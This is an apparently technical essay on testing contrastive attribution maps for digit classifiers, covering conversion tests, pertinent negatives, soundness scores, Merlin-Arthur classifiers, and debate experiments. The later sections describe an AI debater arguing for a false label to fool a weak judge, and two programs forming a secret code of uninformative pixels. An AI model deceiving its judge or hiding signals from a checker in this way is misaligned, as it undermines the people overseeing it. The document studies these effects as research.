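A deletion curve tracks the probability of a single label. When that probability falls, the curve doesn't show which label gained, so a map gets no more credit for turning an 8 into a clean 3 than for turning it into a smudge. But someone who asks "why a 7?" usually means "why a 7 and not a 1?", and pointing to the stem doesn't answer that question, because a 1 also has a stem. On this view, a good map finds the pixels that separate two labels. The natural test is to change those pixels and see whether the classifier switches from one label to the other.

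Contrast is most useful when labels are easy to confuse. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, give the example of telling flu from pneumonia. A microwave and an airplane differ in so many ways that listing the differences would probably overwhelm the reader. Many pairs of digits are more like flu and pneumonia, since they share most of their strokes.

The classifier's scores often indicate which rival label to ask about. *CEM MNIST.ipynb*, a notebook that demonstrates the method of Dhurandhar and colleagues, includes a 3 that scores 19.4 for "3", 14.4 for "5" and no more than about 1 for any other label. The sensible question about this image is therefore why it isn't a 5. The difference between two such scores, before the softmax, is the log-odds of one label over the other. Here it is about 5, so the network gives "3" about 140 times the probability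 of "5".

### Erasing part of an 8

Shrikumar and colleagues built a test around this kind of question when they introduced DeepLIFT. Their classifier was a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST. For each image, the test works as follows:

1. Pick a target digit, such as 3 for an image of an 8.
2. Compute one attribution map for the original label and another for the target label.
3. Subtract the target's map from the original's, pixel by pixel.
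4. Erase the pixels with the largest differences, highest first. Skip any pixel whose difference isn't positive, and stop at 157 pixels, or 20% of the image.
5. Run the classifier on the erased image and measure how far the log-odds have moved towards the target.

If s₀ and sₜ are the scores for the original and target labels, x is the image and x′ is the erased image, the result is

shift = [s₀(x) − sₜ(x)] − [s₀(x′) − sₜ(x′)]

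A larger shift is better. *c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) lists the conversions as 8 to 3, 8 to 6, 9 to 1 and 4 to 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran the test on about a thousand images per original digit. They compared DeepLIFT with gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. DeepLIFT did best. Integrated gradients gave similar results with 5 and 10 steps, so more steps would probably not have helped. Guided backpropagation separated the digits poorly, perhaps because this version of the gradient discards negative values on the way back through the network, and those values are the evidence against a label.

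DeepLIFT's lead depended on a rule called RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative inputs to a neuron separately so they don't cancel out. Performance dropped when the researchers replaced it with a simpler rule on various layers. They reported the results as boxplots without averages, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the lead.

The people who designed this test also invented the method that scored best on it, which is a reason to look for reruns. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, repeated the 8-to-3 conversion on the same trained network. It compared SHAP, LIME and two versions of DeepLIFT, and concluded that maps closer to the true Shapley values shift the log-odds further. The evidence is weak because it comes from 20 images. The methods were also applied to different quantities, with SHAP and LIME explaining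 the network's final output and both versions of DeepLIFT explaining the layer before the softmax.

Vu and colleagues object that the log-odds test came without a detailed analysis and suits only small grey images. Their own measure keeps a map's top pixels fixed and looks for the smallest change to the rest of the image that alters the label. If the fixed pixels matter, that change should be large. On 4s, 8s and 9s, this measure ranked the methods in the same order as the log-odds test, except that DeepLIFT ranked differently on 4s and 8s. This exception matters because the log-odds test was meant to vindicate DeepLIFT.

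### The conversion on four pixels

For the toy classifier, the log-odds of "7" over "1" are s7 − s1 = 2·max(a, b) − 3d − 1. A clean 7 has log-odds of +1. Erasing both bar pixels, a and b, lowers the log-odds by 2, to −1, and turns the 7 into a 1. Erasing c and a, the first two pixels in occlusion's order, leaves the log-odds unchanged because b is still there.

Subtracting the two maps, as the test requires, helps some methods but not others. Integrated gradients gives (1, 1, 1, 0) for s7 and (0, 0, 1, 0) for s1, so the difference is (1, 1, 0, 0). The stem cancels, and the test erases the two pixels it should. Occlusion gives (0, 0, 1, 0) for both labels. The difference is zero everywhere, so the test erases nothing and the shift is still 0.

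The result also depends on how many pixels the test can erase. If it could erase only one, every map would get a shift of 0, since either bar pixel is enough to keep the 7. The actual limit of 157 pixels is too high. That can be most of a digit's ink, so a map could score well because the test erased nearly the whole digit, if this lowers the target label's score less than the original label's. The rule against erasing pixels without a positive difference gives some protection, but a shorter curve, with the log-odds recorded after every few pixels, would give more.

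A large shift also doesn't guarantee that the image now looks like the target, or even that the classifier labels it as the target, because log-odds compare only two of the ten labels. If erasing part of an 8 lowers the score for "8" by 10 points and the score for "3" by 2, the log-odds shift by 8 points toward "3", but the network may now classify the image as a 5.

### Patching in ink from another image

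All four conversions go from a digit with more strokes to one with fewer. An 8 roughly contains a 3, and a 9 contains a 1. Erasing replaces ink with black, so it can't turn a digit into one that needs extra strokes. For example, it can't add the bar that would turn a 1 into a 7 or the left side that would turn a 3 into an 8. It also can't convert in either direction between digits that each have a stroke the other lacks, such as 2 and 5.

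Patching removes this limit because the tester copies pixels from a second image that has the target label instead of painting them black, which can add ink as well as remove it. In the toy example, a 1 with only a stem (c = 1 and the other pixels empty) has log-odds of −1 for "7" over "1". Copying a from the clean 7 raises them to +1, and copying b as well has no further effect. The stem is the same in both images, so it never takes up a step, whichever map is tested. Going from 7 to 1 takes two pixels and going from 1 to 7 takes one, because both bar pixels have to be removed to make a 1 but only one has to be added to make a 7.

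Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, ran such a test on MNIST with a network that had 99.72% accuracy. They compared an image of a 1 with an image of a 7 and found 109 pixels whose values differed by more than 0.05. Each method ranked these pixels. The researchers then copied them from the 7 into the 1 in ranked order and recorded the probability of "7" as the number of copied pixels grew. Every ranking ends with the same pixels copied, so any difference between the probability curves comes from the order.

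| Order of patching | Pixels needed for P("7") ≥ 0.5 | Pixels needed for P("7") ≥ 0.9 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, pixels changed in small steps | 4 | 6 | 0.893 |
| Shapley values, pixels changed all at once | 5 | 6 | 0.892 |
| Equal Surplus | 5 | 7 | 0.876 |
| Largest difference in brightness first | 14 | 21 | 0.582 |
| Random (mean of 200 orders) | – | – | 0.109 |

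The first row is the paper's own method, which divides each pixel's change into ten steps and treats every step as a player in the game. The random orders are a control. Copying a few randomly chosen pixels from a 7 doesn't produce a "7", so the network isn't simply close to changing its label.

The two Shapley methods differ by 0.0012 on one pair of images, with values estimated from 200 random orders, which is too little evidence to prefer either. Equal Surplus credits each pixel with the effect of changing it alone and divides the remainder equally, so its ranking ignores interactions between pixels. It still came close to the Shapley methods, which suggests that these interactions mattered little for this pair.

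The large gap between the Shapley orders and the brightness order is also less impressive than it looks. Sorting by brightness doesn't use the classifier, whereas Shapley values are computed by patching these same pixels in random orders, which is much like the test itself. A comparison with integrated gradients or DeepLIFT would have been more informative, because they compute their scores differently.

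A larger study came to a different conclusion about simple differences in brightness. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021), Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues trained 45 image generators, one for each pair of digits, to redraw one digit as the other. They kept a redrawn image only if the classifier gave the new label a probability of at least 0.8. Then they copied the highlighted pixels from the real image into the redrawn one and measured how far the probability of the original label recovered. Their score is the area under the curve of this recovery as the copied region grows, averaged over images and all pairs of digits. A higher score is better.

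They scored each attribution method twice, once in its usual form and once with the redrawn digit as the baseline:

| Method | VGG network, usual form | VGG network, redrawn digit as baseline | ResNet, usual form | ResNet, redrawn digit as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Gradient times input | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
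| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Grad-CAM makes coarse maps from a late layer of the network, and guided Grad-CAM sharpens them with guided backpropagation. Random maps scored 0.46 on both networks. Every method scored higher when it compared the digit with a rival than it did in its usual form. This is good evidence that contrast helps, although the test itself measures contrast and so favours maps made to show it.

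The plain brightness difference between the two images scored 0.84 on the first network and 0.83 on the second, and no attribution method scored higher on either. Eckstein and colleagues attribute this to their generators, which often make only minimal changes, so nearly every pixel that differs matters. The brightness difference did badly in the 1-to-7 test because a real 1 and a real 7 also differ in slant, thickness and position, and ranking pixels by brightness difference doesn't separate those differences from the bar. *GANMEX* (2020) reports a similar problem with baselines taken from the training images, which had so little in common with the original that stray scores appeared all over the maps.

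The choice of partner therefore determines how hard a patch test is. With a minimal partner, a map that ignores the classifier can get a top score, so a high score doesn't show that the map reflects the network. A real partner is a better test of attribution because the map has to separate relevant from irrelevant differences. Each generator took about five days to train on a single graphics processor, or roughly 225 days for all the pairs of digits. Leaving out failed redrawings may also bias the results towards images that are easy to convert.

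### Evidence from missing ink

An erasing test can't check whether blank space, such as the gap on the left of a 3, matters. A map made with a black baseline assigns that space no attribution. *GANMEX* notes that some maps for MNIST look much like the input digit and leave out the entire background.

Dhurandhar and colleagues treat missing ink as evidence. They borrow two terms from medicine. A pertinent positive is something whose presence is enough to justify the conclusion, and a pertinent negative is something that must be absent for the conclusion to hold. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever may have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu.

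For a digit, a pertinent positive is a small part of the existing ink that gets the same label by itself. A pertinent negative is a small amount of new ink that would change the label. The method finds the second by searching for an addition δ that minimises

c·f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

where f(δ) = max{ score of the original label − highest other score, −κ }, with both scores computed on x + δ. The first term pushes another label into the lead, and κ sets how large a lead the search aims for. The next two keep the added ink sparse and faint. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress digits and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the last term penalises additions that don't look like part of a digit. The search for a pertinent positive uses a similar formula but may only keep ink that is already there.

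In the toy 7, the pertinent negative is ink at d. Just over a third of full ink there changes the label, and full ink cuts the probability of "7" to 0.119. The pertinent positive is just over half of full ink in one bar pixel. Neither conversion test could have found d, because erasing leaves it black and so does patching from the stem-only 1, which has no ink there.

Dhurandhar and colleagues used a convolutional network with 99.4% accuracy on MNIST. For one 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would make the network classify it as a 5. Adding a horizontal line turned a 4 into a 9, and another addition turned a 7 into a 9. The pertinent positive for a 2 was only a small piece of its tail. Adding the autoencoder made this piece thicker and easier for a person to recognise but did not make the network more confident in it, so the autoencoder improved plausibility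 here more than faithfulness.

The researchers then ran the results through the classifier. Every pertinent positive kept the original label and every pertinent negative changed it. This 100% score confirms only that the search worked, because the search selects its answer from changes that already satisfy the condition on the label. The score doesn't show that the added line is the smallest possible, or that it is the only absence that matters.

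A pertinent negative is something whose absence from the image supports the label. It is easy to confuse with a negative score in an attribution map, which marks something present in the image that counts against the label, like a stray curl on a 4. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that people who ask "why this label?" mainly want the supporting evidence, which includes the empty gap at the top of the 4.

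They also write that LRP and LIME don't highlight this kind of evidence. In their examples, which stored an empty pixel as 0, LRP left the background neutral. Bach and colleagues stored it as −1 and their maps did mark the background, so the stored value can determine whether a map shows empty pixels.

Vu and colleagues found something similar with a 4. Of the methods they compared, only SHAP marked the black gap at the top as important, though its map otherwise looked worse than several others. By definition, SHAP replaces a missing pixel with its expected value in the data instead of black, so a black pixel can receive a score. They write that filling the gap would turn the 4 into a 0, but a 9 seems more likely. Running the classifier on the filled image would show which label it assigns.

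Eckstein and colleagues provide a stronger test with an artificial dataset. Each image contains two of three shapes and is labeled with the missing one. On their VGG network, integrated gradients in its usual form scored 0.48, the same as a random map. With a redrawn image as the baseline, it scored 0.91. This suggests that the method could find the evidence, but the usual baseline prevented it from doing so.

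A typical image of the rival digit can also serve as the baseline. In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) compared 300 examples of a 5 with a median 3. Their maps showed that a 5 should have ink at the top left and none at the top right or bottom left. They then trained new networks to tell 5s from each other digit using only the selected pixels, which made up 8 to 20% of the image. Accuracy fell by at most 1.44 percentage points. This shows that the pixels contain enough information to separate the digits, but not that the original network used them, since the new networks learned the task from scratch.

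More recent work still often relies on looking at the maps. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) introduces a method called DFAX and colours its 100 highest-scoring pixels on MNIST digits, using different colours for ink and background. Those pixels include both kinds, and the paper calls the background ones critical. The pictures make that plausible, but adding ink at those background pixels and recording the change in log-odds would test it directly.

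### Pairs of letters

Several pairs of letters in notMNIST, which covers A to J, suit the same tests. The best is E and F, which in most plain fonts differ only in the bottom bar. Erasing that bar should turn an E into an F, and patching it into an F should do the reverse. G and C are also a good pair, because removing the crossbar of a G leaves something close to a C. In fonts without serifs, erasing everything but one vertical stroke should turn an H, an E or an F into an I.

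Printed letters have an advantage over handwriting here. An E and an F from the same font differ in little more than the E's bottom bar, so if a tester can match the letters by font and line them up, no generator is needed to turn one into the other. It would then be unusually clear which pixels an attribution method should highlight, but subtracting one image from the other would find the bar just as well. Pairing letters from different fonts would make the test harder and more informative.

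A fixed budget of 157 pixels would need adjusting, since it might be several times larger than the bottom bar of a thin E but too small to cover the bar of a very bold one. A limit based on a share of the letter's ink would be fairer. The hand-cleaned part of the dataset is safer to use, because an F mislabeled "E" has no bottom bar for the map to highlight. Nobody appears to have published such a test on notMNIST.

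## Checking that the same method cannot justify a wrong label

Suppose an attribution method finds a few pixels in an 8 that are enough for the classifier to answer "8". If the same method can also find a few pixels in that 8 that make the classifier answer "5", then finding pixels for "8" is only weak evidence of a good explanation. This test leaves the digit unchanged and uses the method to look for pixels that support a label the classifier rejected. The conversion tests also use maps for more than one label, but they edit the digit.

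Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, use this point against insertion tests, which replace all but the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral value and check whether the label survives. They argue that a surviving label does not show that the remaining pixels produced it, because the positions of the replaced pixels can carry a signal too. The shape of the mask can push a classifier towards a label that has little to do with the picture.

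Their examples come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. A network gave one photograph the label "bird" with a probability of at least 0.99, and gave "frog" at most 0.00001. The same procedure learned a mask for "bird" with an insertion area of 0.90 and a mask for "frog" with an area of 0.71, so the high area for "bird" is weaker evidence than it looks. On a photograph of a ship, the areas were 0.94 for "ship" and 0.18 for "cat".

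### Completeness and soundness

Gupta and colleagues borrow the terms "complete" and "sound" from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove any false one. Here the statement is that the classifier gives image x the label a, and the map serves as the proof. The probability f(x, a) that the classifier computes from the whole image measures how true the statement is. The strength of the proof, g, is the average probability of label a as the number of kept pixels goes from one to all of them, which is essentially the insertion area.

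completeness(x, a) = min{ max(g, ε₁) / f(x, a), 1 }

soundness(x, a) = min{ max(f(x, a), ε₂) / g, 1 }

Completeness falls below 1 when g is smaller than f, and soundness falls below 1 when g is larger than f. The small constants ε₁ and ε₂ keep labels with tiny probabilities from dominating the result. For each image, the researchers take the lowest completeness and the lowest soundness over all labels, then average each over the images, so a method has to supply a map for every label. An ordinary insertion test gives a higher score for a larger g on one label, while these two scores are both high only when g is close to f for all labels.

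In one example, a network gave a photograph the label "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. One version of the researchers' own method produced maps with areas of 0.70 and 0.29 for the two labels. Its completeness was perfect, but its soundness was only 0.44 because the area for "desktop computer" was more than twice the classifier's probability. A version with smoother masks had areas of 0.65 and 0.15. Its completeness was slightly lower, at 0.97, but its soundness was 0.89 (calculated before rounding).

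### Soundness on four pixels

The toy classifier gives the clean 7 the label "7" with probability 0.731 and "1" with probability 0.269. Keeping only pixel a and blanking the rest still gives "7" at 0.731, so a single bar pixel is a complete mask. Keeping only c, the stem, gives "1" at 0.731. The evidence for the wrong label therefore appears exactly as strong as the evidence for the right one.

These are the worst-case scores for three ways of ranking the pixels, with black filling and both constants set to zero:

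| Ranking | Order for "7" | Order for "1" | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order for each label | a, b, c, d | c, d, a, b | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Order for "7" used for both labels | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-pixel occlusion | c, a, b, d | c, a, b, d | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The stem isn't really evidence for "1", although the top row makes the method look unsound. The classifier labels a completely black image "1" with probability 0.731, so keeping c adds nothing. Keeping only d, which is empty, produces that same black image and does just as well. A fair test has to subtract the probability that the black image gets for each label. Pixel a then raises the probability of "7" by 0.462, and no set of pixels from the clean 7 raises the probability of "1".

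The formulas for completeness and soundness don't include this subtraction. It could matter on MNIST, because a network has to label even a black image, and the digit it rates most likely there starts every test with an advantage that doesn't come from the kept pixels. Random filling doesn't remove the problem. If every pixel of the toy image is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the probability of "1" still averages 0.645 with no pixels kept.

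The middle row of the table is more troubling. A method that ranks the pixels for the predicted label and then returns the same ranking for every other label gets a perfect score, because it never searches for pixels that would justify a wrong label.

### Smoothness penalties and a way to cheat

The method that Gupta and colleagues designed learns a separate mask M for each label. M has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The search pastes the kept part of the image onto random training images x̄ and minimises

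average of −log f(M·x + (1 − M)·x̄, a) + λ₁·(sum of M) + λ₂·TV(M)

The first term makes label *a* probable despite the distracting background, and the next keeps the mask small. TV, or total variation, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values. It is low for a mask made of a few solid patches and high for one made of scattered dots. The researchers learn the mask at a quarter of the image's width and height and then enlarge it, which also smooths the mask.

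Others had used both tricks before, mainly because smooth masks look better to people. Looks are a matter of plausibility, and Gupta and colleagues wanted a reason that has to do with the classifier. They found one in soundness. They tested the method on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and compared it with gradient times input and with an earlier masking network by Phang and colleagues:

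| Method | Insertion area | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, default settings | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Learned mask, weaker TV penalty | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Learned mask, full resolution | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Learned mask, grey filling during the search | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
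| Random map | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Judging by insertion alone, we would pick the version with the weaker penalty. But that version is less sound than a random map, because it can justify labels the network rejected. I think this is the best single argument for the test. Soundness shouldn't be read by itself either, because a random map rarely justifies any label, including a wrong one.

The network from Phang and colleagues has high soundness because it uses the shortcut in the toy table, returning the same mask for every label. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method do this, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness didn't fall. They suggest also measuring completeness only for the wrong labels, on images where the runner-up label has a probability of at least 0.01. Methods that reuse one mask do badly on that measure.

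The researchers prove a result for linear classifiers that helps explain why smoothness helps. Such a classifier adds up a contribution from each of d inputs and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. Even when the total is clearly positive, some contributions are usually negative, and a mask that keeps only those changes the output to "no". Suppose instead that the inputs are shuffled and a mask must keep one unbroken run of them. A long enough run is a representative sample of the contributions, so its sum almost always has the same sign as the total. If γ is the classifier's margin, then with high probability some run of length proportional to (1/γ²)·log d supports the right answer and no run of that length supports the wrong one.

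After the shuffle, neighbouring inputs are unrelated, so the benefit in this proof comes from having fewer masks to choose from and doesn't depend on objects forming solid patches.

None of these experiments used MNIST. The closest used CIFAR-10, whose images are only slightly larger. There, raising the penalty from zero to its strongest setting increased soundness from 0.17 to 0.57 and cut completeness from 0.92 to 0.77. It's unclear whether the tradeoff would be as good on digits. Strokes and the gap at the top of some 4s are only a few pixels wide, so a penalty strong enough to block false masks might also blur the detail that distinguishes two digits.

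### Comparing the maps for different labels

Learning a mask for every label of every image takes a lot of computing. A check that needs less computing produces two ordinary attribution maps, one for the correct label and one for a complementary label, and measures how much they differ. A complementary label is a class that the image does not belong to. The term comes from Ishida and colleagues, who used it in 2017 for a cheap kind of training data in which an annotator names such a class.

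Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, used the straight-line distance between the two maps: subtract them pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Their own method, MIP-IN, trains an inverse for each layer of the network and uses these inverses to trace the output back to the pixels. They computed average distances over 5,000 MNIST images for a small convolutional network:

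| Method | Average distance between maps |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 7.18 |
| LRP | 6.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.45 |
| Deconvnet | 6.42 |
| MIP-IN | 5.53 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 3.62 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.01 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.91 |

Deconvnet runs the network's filters in reverse and discards negative values as it goes. Deep Taylor decomposition is closely related to LRP, and PatternAttribution is a version of deep Taylor decomposition that learns part of its rule from data. The low distance for guided backpropagation is consistent with its poor results in the digit conversion test. If a method produces nearly the same map for "8" and "3", subtracting one map from the other leaves little to erase.

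A small distance between the maps for the two labels is a bad sign. On the toy 7, one-pixel occlusion gives the same map for both labels, so the distance is zero. Integrated gradients gives two maps that differ only on the bar, and the distance between them is 1.41.

A large distance is much weaker evidence. Replacing the map for "1" with the nonsensical (0, 0, 0, 5) would raise the distance to 5.29. Multiplying all the scores by ten would also multiply the distance by ten, so comparisons between methods mean little unless their maps share a scale. Deng and colleagues had a similar problem with deep Taylor decomposition. Its two maps were practically identical for some images, but for others one map was zero everywhere, which produced a large distance without any useful contrast. They classed the method as insensitive to the label despite its middling average distance.

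The ranking also depends on the network. Deconvnet was insensitive to the label on VGG19, a much deeper network for photographs, but not on the MNIST network. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the MNIST network has only one max-pooling layer, which shrinks the image by keeping the largest value in each small block.

An earlier paper, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019), builds the comparison between labels into the map itself. Gupta and Arora looked at gradient-times-input maps of a handwritten 3 for several labels, and the 3 was clearly visible in all of them. Many pixels had positive scores for more than one label, so a positive score for "3" did little to distinguish it from the other labels.

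Their remedy is to compare each pixel's scores across labels. The method computes one map per label, so ten for MNIST. A pixel with a positive score for the chosen label stays in the final map only if no other label gives it a higher score. A pixel with a negative score stays only if no other label gives it a lower one. All other pixels get zero.

This check requires scores that are comparable across labels. Gupta and Arora rely on the rule that the pixel scores for a label add up to the classifier's score for that label, so each pixel score is a share of the total. (They also call this rule "completeness", but it is unrelated to the completeness of a mask.) Gradient times input satisfies the rule exactly in networks of rectified linear units without additive constants. In a network with such constants, they found that the sum was still roughly proportional to the score.

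Competition keeps pixels a and b when applied to the integrated-gradients scores for the toy 7. Pixel c is a tie, with 1 point for each label. Gupta and Arora's description requires the winning score to be higher than the rest, which removes c, but their algorithm accepts ties, which keeps it. Exact ties must be rare in a real network, but near-ties are probably common, and the rule treats them harshly. A pixel that scores 5.0 for "4" and 4.9 for "9" keeps all 5 points, while one that scores 4.9 for "4" and 5.0 for "9" drops to zero. Subtracting the maps would give both pixels a score close to zero, which seems a better description of a stroke the two digits share.

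The evidence for competition comes mostly from checks on networks with randomised weights or labels, where the competitive maps go nearly blank. With random scores and ten labels, a pixel has about a one-in-five chance of surviving, because its score must be either the highest positive one or the lowest negative one. Most of the map would therefore disappear even if competition kept the wrong pixels in a properly trained network.

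### A classifier trained with an opponent

The checks so far take the classifier as given. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, instead train a classifier that is hard to fool with bad evidence. The names come from complexity theory, where Merlin is a powerful prover and Arthur is a limited verifier who checks the proofs.

In their system, Arthur is a classifier that labels an image from a small set of its pixels. Two programs, Merlin and Morgana, each select pixels from the same image. Merlin selects pixels to make Arthur give the correct label, and Morgana selects pixels to make Arthur give a wrong one. Arthur is not told which program selected the pixels, and it can answer "Don't know". Training rewards Arthur for giving the correct label with Merlin's pixels and for avoiding a wrong label with Morgana's.

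Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can develop a secret code. For example, Merlin could send an empty pixel from the top left corner of every 2 and one from the bottom right corner of every 4. Nearly all digits are empty in both corners, so neither pixel helps identify the digit. Arthur could still learn the code and label every image correctly. Morgana breaks the code by sending the bottom right corner of a 2.

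Wäldchen and colleagues saw something like this on MNIST when they trained the system on the digits 1 to 5. They measured how much information was in the choice of pixels and how much was in the pixels themselves. Without Morgana, Arthur made few errors even when the pixels were uninformative. Adding Morgana removed the code even for small masks, and Arthur made more errors on those masks because it then depended on what the pixels showed.

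Learned masks can create features that were never in the image. For example, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the classifier's score, and Wäldchen and colleagues point out that this resembles Merlin working without Morgana.

The guarantee is about precision. Take the pixels that Merlin selected from one image, find every image with the same values at those pixels, and count how many have the same label. Precision is that share, averaged over images. For two classes, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

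precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B)

ε_c is the rate at which Merlin fails and ε_s is the rate at which Morgana succeeds, each taken from the class where it is higher. Both can be measured on test images. B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. If both error rates are 5% and the other quantities are 1, precision is at least 0.90.

The problem is with α and κ. α compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's on images that contain pixels Merlin could have used. If Morgana searches poorly, its failures prove little. The researchers argue that α should be reasonably large when Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's.

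κ measures a quirk of the data, which they illustrate with 14 pictures. One class has six pictures of a single fish, each different, and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures of a single fruit and one of all six fish. If Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur gets 12 of the 14 right. But each individual fish appears once in each class, so it contains no information about the class. In this dataset κ is 6, and with 5% error rates a κ of 6 would lower the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.71.

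Nobody knows how to calculate κ for a dataset like MNIST. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and 1/α are modest, and they conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to exploit a large κ even if the data had one. So the guarantee is a theorem that depends on an unproven assumption.

To check the assumption, they trained the system on 2s and 4s and on 6s and 9s, and compared the guaranteed precision with the measured precision. Measured precision was always above the guarantee. The two were close for large masks, but the guarantee dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the digits. In one example, 13 images shared the pixels Merlin had selected from a 4, and all 13 were 4s. In another, all 16 images that shared the pixels selected from a 2 were 2s. These counts are encouraging but small, and 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true precision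 of about 80% for that set of pixels.

In *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, Turan defines completeness and soundness for more than two classes and describes early tests on photographs of house numbers. The masks for the digit 1 mostly fell where the 1s were, though he says the method needs further improvement for complex datasets.

A more basic limit for testing attribution maps is that the guarantee covers only Arthur, a classifier trained for this purpose, and does not extend to ordinary networks that are already trained. A tester can still run a deceptive selector against any classifier to see how easily selected pixels produce a wrong label.

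### Two programs argue over a digit

Merlin and Morgana never see each other's selections, whereas in debate, a technique from AI safety research, two opponents take turns presenting evidence to the same judge. Researchers hope that a weak judge can reach the right answer when each side has a reason to expose the other's errors.

A 2018 experiment tried this on MNIST by having two programs debate an image's label. The judge was a convolutional network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen inked pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six such pixels and 48.2% with four. Only the two programs had access to the whole image. One had to defend the true label and the other a false one. Each committed to its label at the start, and then they took turns revealing one inked pixel at a time. The program whose label the judge scored higher won.

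The honest program won 88.9% of the debates with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the liar chose half the pixels and could pick the most promising of nine false labels. In these debates, the liar had to commit to its label in advance. When it did not, and any wrong answer from the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest program won only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

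For attribution, this is a stricter test than keeping the highlighted pixels and blanking the rest, because the supporting pixels must still support the label after an opponent adds the most damaging pixels it can find. But the comparison with random pixels overstates the benefit of debate, because the honest program also gets to choose good evidence. A better control is a single adviser that picks both a label and all the pixels.

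A later replication added that control. It used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images, each in an original and an altered version, divided each image into 36 cells, and showed the judge four of them. With a judge trained on random cells and then frozen, as in 2018, debate led to the right label 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than the single adviser did. But averaging the judge's output over random selections of cells, with no skilled player, came within 2.9 points of debate at its best.

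The replication's main criticism is that the 2018 judge treated selected pixels as if they were random. Debate lost its advantage when the judge could train on the evidence the players chose. On MNIST, the judge was right 95.8% of the time with the single adviser and at most 92.3% with debate. When it could also see which labels the players were defending, the figures were 94.4% and 94.1%. The opponent seems to have helped the frozen judge mainly by preventing the other player from using rare combinations of cells that fool it. However, *my personal research agenda version 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports MNIST experiments in which debate reached about 95% accuracy and a single adviser about 90%, so the comparison isn't settled.

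Like the frozen judge, an ordinary digit classifier has not been trained on selected pixels. In the replication, the single adviser chose the true label less often when it searched harder for convincing cells. The drop was only about 3 points on MNIST but more than 20 on some of the other data. A better search for supporting pixels can therefore produce worse explanations, which is a reason to check soundness whenever a method learns its masks by optimisation.

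### When the wrong label has real support

Some wrong labels are reasonable. A 4 whose top nearly closes looks a lot like a 9, so the image contains real evidence for "9", and it would be unfair to count finding that evidence as a failure of the method.

The definition of soundness partly answers the objection, because it compares the strength of the mask with the classifier's own probability. If the classifier gives the 4 a 30% chance of being a 9, the method loses points only when a mask raises the average probability of "9" above 0.3.

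But this works only if the probabilities reflect the ambiguity, and often they don't. Gupta and colleagues show photographs that contain both elephants and zebras, but a network gave high probability to only one label. Their method found a sensible mask for each animal. Under the soundness formula, the mask for the less probable animal would count as a failure, even though that animal is in the photograph. They leave images with several correct labels to future work.

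Digits have a similar problem because some of them contain others. If hidden pixels are filled with black, a mask for "3" can hide the left side of an 8, and the classifier will correctly label the result "3". All the ink it used was in the original image, and the only false information is that the hidden pixels now look empty. A low soundness score on MNIST might therefore mean that the method exploits odd mask shapes, or only that many of the test images were 8s.

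Arthur's "Don't know" helps here, since a classifier trained on partial images can learn that a hidden pixel might have contained ink. For an ordinary classifier, the simplest remedy is to report soundness separately for each pair of labels. An 8 passing for a 3 is unsurprising, but an 8 passing for a 4 would suggest a problem with the mask. The pairs mattered in the 2018 debate, where the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, with 5s passing for 8s and 4s for 9s. The honest program could reveal only inked pixels, so it could not point to the gap in the 4.

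The notMNIST letters would need the same care, because an E contains an F. Nobody appears to have measured soundness on notMNIST, or on MNIST with the formulas of Gupta and colleagues.

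## Building data and models whose answer is known

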